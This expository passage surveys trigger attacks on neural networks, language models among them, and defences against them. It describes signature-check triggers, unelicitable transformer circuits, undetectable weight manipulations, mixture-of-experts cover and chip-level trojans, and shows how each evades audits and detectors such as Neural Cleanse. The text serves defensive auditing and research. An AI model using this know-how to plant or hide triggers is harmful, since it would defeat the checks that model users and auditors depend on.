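Test generators and solvers fail against such a check, so an auditor who finds that no test activated a backdoor has learned almost nothing about whether the graph contains a trigger of this kind.

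Searching for suspicious structure still works, because the signature check's result never changes in any test and yet could change the model's output. The check may be hard to recognise from its operators, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that some checks fit into a network of only four layers, so a deep model need not become any deeper. The auditor can still find the check without identifying the signature scheme, by looking for a value that comes from the input, stays constant on ordinary data and overrides the output when changed by hand.

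The auditor can also disable the check by fixing its result at "not passed". According to the same proof, nobody without the private key can find an input for which this changes the model's answer, so ordinary users are unaffected.

Proving bad intent is harder, because the auditor cannot demonstrate the attack on a real input. The publisher might also have an innocent explanation, since *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) suggests that a secret built into a model could prove who trained it. But a check that can override the model's answer gives the key holder the same power whatever its stated purpose, so a cautious user should remove it.

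### Protected triggers in language models

*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) extends this kind of protection to language models. A backdoor is unelicitable if a defender cannot make it activate, even with full access to the model. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns and colleagues wrote the check directly into the model's weights. An audit limited to operators and connections could therefore miss both the check and the trigger.

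Kaneko proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker cannot get the same protection by poisoning the training data. Suppose the attacker tries to teach the model a secret rule through training examples labelled "trigger" or "no trigger". If the training succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker's training also fails.

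Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. When the secret was a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful as the number of examples grew. Neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The proof is of little help to someone auditing a downloaded graph, because it assumes a defender who already has examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and an auditor seldom does. It also covers only attackers who insert the backdoor through training labels. An attacker who writes operators or weights directly can install a rule that no training could produce. Attackers can therefore hide a trigger better with an architectural backdoor than with a poisoned dataset, but the backdoor's operators remain visible in the file.

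### Backdoors whose presence is hidden

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved white-box results, but for much simpler models. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. A malicious trainer replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a type of problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that some newer encryption methods rely on. They give a similar result for a one-layer network with ReLU.

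The trainer uses the right program and the right data, so checking either one reveals nothing. The user can defend against this by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the trainer used them. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. This defence also doesn't help when the user relies on the trainer's expertise and not just on its computers.

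These white-box backdoors have practical weaknesses. In the main example, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues add that someone without the key can manipulate that model even more effectively than the key's owner, so the backdoor is hard to detect but gives its owner no advantage over other attackers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also points out that the proof requires a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, whereas most modern networks have many trained layers.

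Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that turns many input values into fewer.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

For these networks, the honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power barely helps distinguish them. For any input, the backdoor's owner can find a clearly different one that the model treats as nearly identical, while nobody else can efficiently find pairs that match as closely. The owner could use this to get something past a system that looks for similar items. A demonstration used pictures of ankle boots.

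A standard ResNet-18 doesn't meet the conditions, because training changes its first layer and ReLU turns all negative values into the same zero. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related ideas to modern networks, and defences that examine the weights failed in its experiments. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't prove full white-box undetectability. A proof would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

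All these attacks hide the backdoor in the model's parameters and leave the graph's operators and connections unchanged. They show that an auditor cannot certify a whole model as free of backdoors, but they don't contradict the narrower finding that a graph contains no unexplained branch.

The closest thing to an exception is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that readers cannot work out what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues describe research from 2024 that used a very strong form of obfuscation to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in some neural networks and language models. Honest models must also contain obfuscated circuits for this to work, because otherwise the presence of such a circuit would be suspicious. The technique is also far too inefficient for practical use. An auditor who found such a circuit in an image classifier today could reject the model without understanding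 it.

### Cover from legitimate branches

An attacker does not need cryptography to hide a backdoor if graphs without backdoors already contain many branches that rarely run. Mixture-of-experts models are the most important case, because the router in each layer sends a token to only a few of the sub-networks, called experts. The others are idle for that token, and some may rarely run because they specialise in rare material, such as an uncommon language.

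Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 32 layers with 64 experts each, or 2,048 in total, and the auditor's test texts never activate 2% of them. About 40 experts then have no measured influence on the output, just as a backdoor would have none during tests. The selection operators in the routers don't indicate a backdoor either, because every clean model of this type has them too.

An auditor can check for departures from the design's regular pattern. In a typical model, the experts in a layer all consist of the same operators, and every router has the same form and reads the model's internal values. An expert with an extra comparison, or a router that also reads the raw token numbers, breaks this pattern. An attacker who follows the pattern exactly has to put the hidden behaviour into the weights, so the routing hides a backdoor made of extra operators much less well than one in the weights.

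The auditor can widen the tests to more languages and subjects to see whether they use the idle experts, or force ordinary text through an idle expert and examine the output. A specialist would probably handle the text badly, but an expert that always pushes the model towards the same unrelated answer would need an explanation. These checks are based on how such models usually work, and their detection rate has not been measured. They could also miss a backdoored expert that responds only to particular texts.

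Graphs without backdoors can also be hard to read. Langford and colleagues expect automated architecture search to make backdoors harder to find. For example, MobileNetV3, a widely used compact model, was designed partly by such a search, and its published code describes its layers in a table of 15 rows of numbers. Some companies may also obfuscate their graphs to stop competitors from copying them. In that case, an auditor should ask for the readable version or report that the graph was too obscure to check.

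### Logic split between the model and the chip

Part of a backdoor can also lie outside the graph. The attack in *(A)iSpy* changes only the weights, and ImpNet adds its branch during compilation. Neither leaves anything in the original graph for the auditor to find, nor does an attack that uses the chip running the model.

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a backdoor into a commercial accelerator, a chip design specialised for neural networks. The backdoor does nothing until the attacker programs it for a particular model, which can happen after the chip is in use. When that model runs, the chip replaces 30 of the model's weights, or 0.069%. In their test, a traffic-sign classifier then mistook stop signs for right-of-way signs in 78.15% of cases when a pattern covered 6.25% of the picture.

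The trojan made the circuit only 0.24% larger and added no running time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model on that chip. The model file never changes, so its hash and signature remain valid and an audit of the graph does not detect the trojan.

Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the same quantized model run in software. This could reveal that something is wrong, but not what the trigger is. Comparing exact scores may work better than comparing labels, because the chip uses the altered weights for every picture, with or without the trigger. The researchers also propose changing the order in which the weights reach the chip, which would disable the backdoor without detecting it, because the trojan could no longer locate the weights it should replace.

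*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. When the trigger is present, one to three neurons in the altered model produce unusually high values, but the model still gives the right answer. A small circuit on the chip detects these values and changes the answer.

| | Altered model on a clean chip | Altered model on the malicious chip |
|---|---|---|
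| Attack success with one internal point | At most 0.6% | 100% |
| Attack success with three internal points | At most 0.6% | 93% to 100% |

Two methods for detecting backdoored models, including Neural Cleanse, flagged none of the altered models. This is unsurprising, since Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that changes the model's answer, and no such change happens on a clean chip. The model contains a signal but no payload, and an auditor who sees only the model cannot know that a chip will respond to the signal.

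The added circuits increased the chip's area by at most 0.1%. They increased power use by less than 0.05% in most designs but by up to 3.4% in one. Amgain and colleagues argue that logic tests and side-channel measurements could not find a trojan this small, but they did not run either. Their argument is plausible for power measurements, because ordinary differences between chips can easily be larger than 3.4%. The argument is weaker if the factory added the circuit and the customer has the original design, because engineers can then compare pictures of the chip with the design file.

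The customer may also have a clean copy of the model to compare with the one on the chip. In one of the paper's scenarios, the customer trains a clean model and the chip's manufacturer secretly alters it. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in the tests, so in the worst case the altered model must have answered at least 2.8% of them differently, which the comparison would reveal. If the customer downloaded a model that was already altered, both copies would give the same answers until the trigger appeared.

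### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who mainly wants a safe model may not need to detect a backdoor. If the architecture is known, the user can rebuild it from trusted code, which removes any added branch, even an unnoticed one. When no trusted code exists, other methods try to disable the backdoor.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. Architectural backdoors have survived it in experiments, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network into one of similar size that the usual training method never changes. A user would probably notice this, because fine-tuning would not change the model's accuracy either.

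The weight sandbox by Langford and colleagues instead surrounds the model with new trainable layers. To see why this can work, suppose the new first layer multiplies each input to the four-input model by 0.9. The trigger 1, 0, 0, 0 then reaches the detector as 0.9, 0, 0, 0. The detector requires a to be exactly 1, so v stays at 0. If the service accepts only inputs between 0 and 1, the backdoor can no longer activate.

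Langford and colleagues used a small convolution as the new first layer and a linear layer as the new last layer. They call the loss of performance minor but give no figures, and they say the backdoors were only partially disabled. An attacker who learned the new layers' weights might be able to calculate a new trigger. The method is also less promising against a backdoor triggered by something the model recognises, such as a German shepherd, because the user trains the new layers to keep the model recognising dogs, which probably preserves the trigger too.

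Another option is to add random noise to the input and average the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this prevents small changes to an input from having a large effect on the averaged answer. The user has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, because a trigger much larger than the noise can still work, and too much noise ruins the model's accuracy. An attacker who targets one particular input can also defeat the averaging by corrupting the answers for all inputs near it.

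Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by asking the model about inputs far from the suspicious one. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of its inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, such as 10, and asks for three results:

```
3 + 10 = 13
4 − 10 = −6
13 + (−6) = 7
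```

The user never asks for 3 + 4 directly, so a wrong answer to that question does no harm. All three results are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the calculation with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same idea works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the correct answer is 2x + 1, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 when x is 3. To find the answer at 3, the user asks about two random points, say 5 and 8, and gets 11 and 17. The line through these points gives 7 at x = 3, which is correct. The user doesn't need to find the backdoor or read the graph, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker hid the backdoor in the operators, the weights or a signature check.

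The main drawback is lower accuracy, because small errors at distant points grow when the user extends the line. The table shows this growth for a model with 1,000 input values, ignoring constant factors.

| What the correct answers are close to | Growth of the error | With 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | n | 1,000 times |
| A linear function with harmless random noise | n^(9/10) | About 500 times |
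| A polynomial of degree d | (n × d²)^d | 16 million times for d = 2 |

For linear functions, the number of questions needed for each answer doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so the method stays practical for large inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a method that produces a complete clean model when the correct answers follow certain simple rules, such as a shallow decision tree.

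The guarantees do not depend on the attacker, but they hold only if the user knows that the correct answers have one of these simple forms and knows how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has a formula of this kind for recognising faces or writing text. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and it presents its results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real models.
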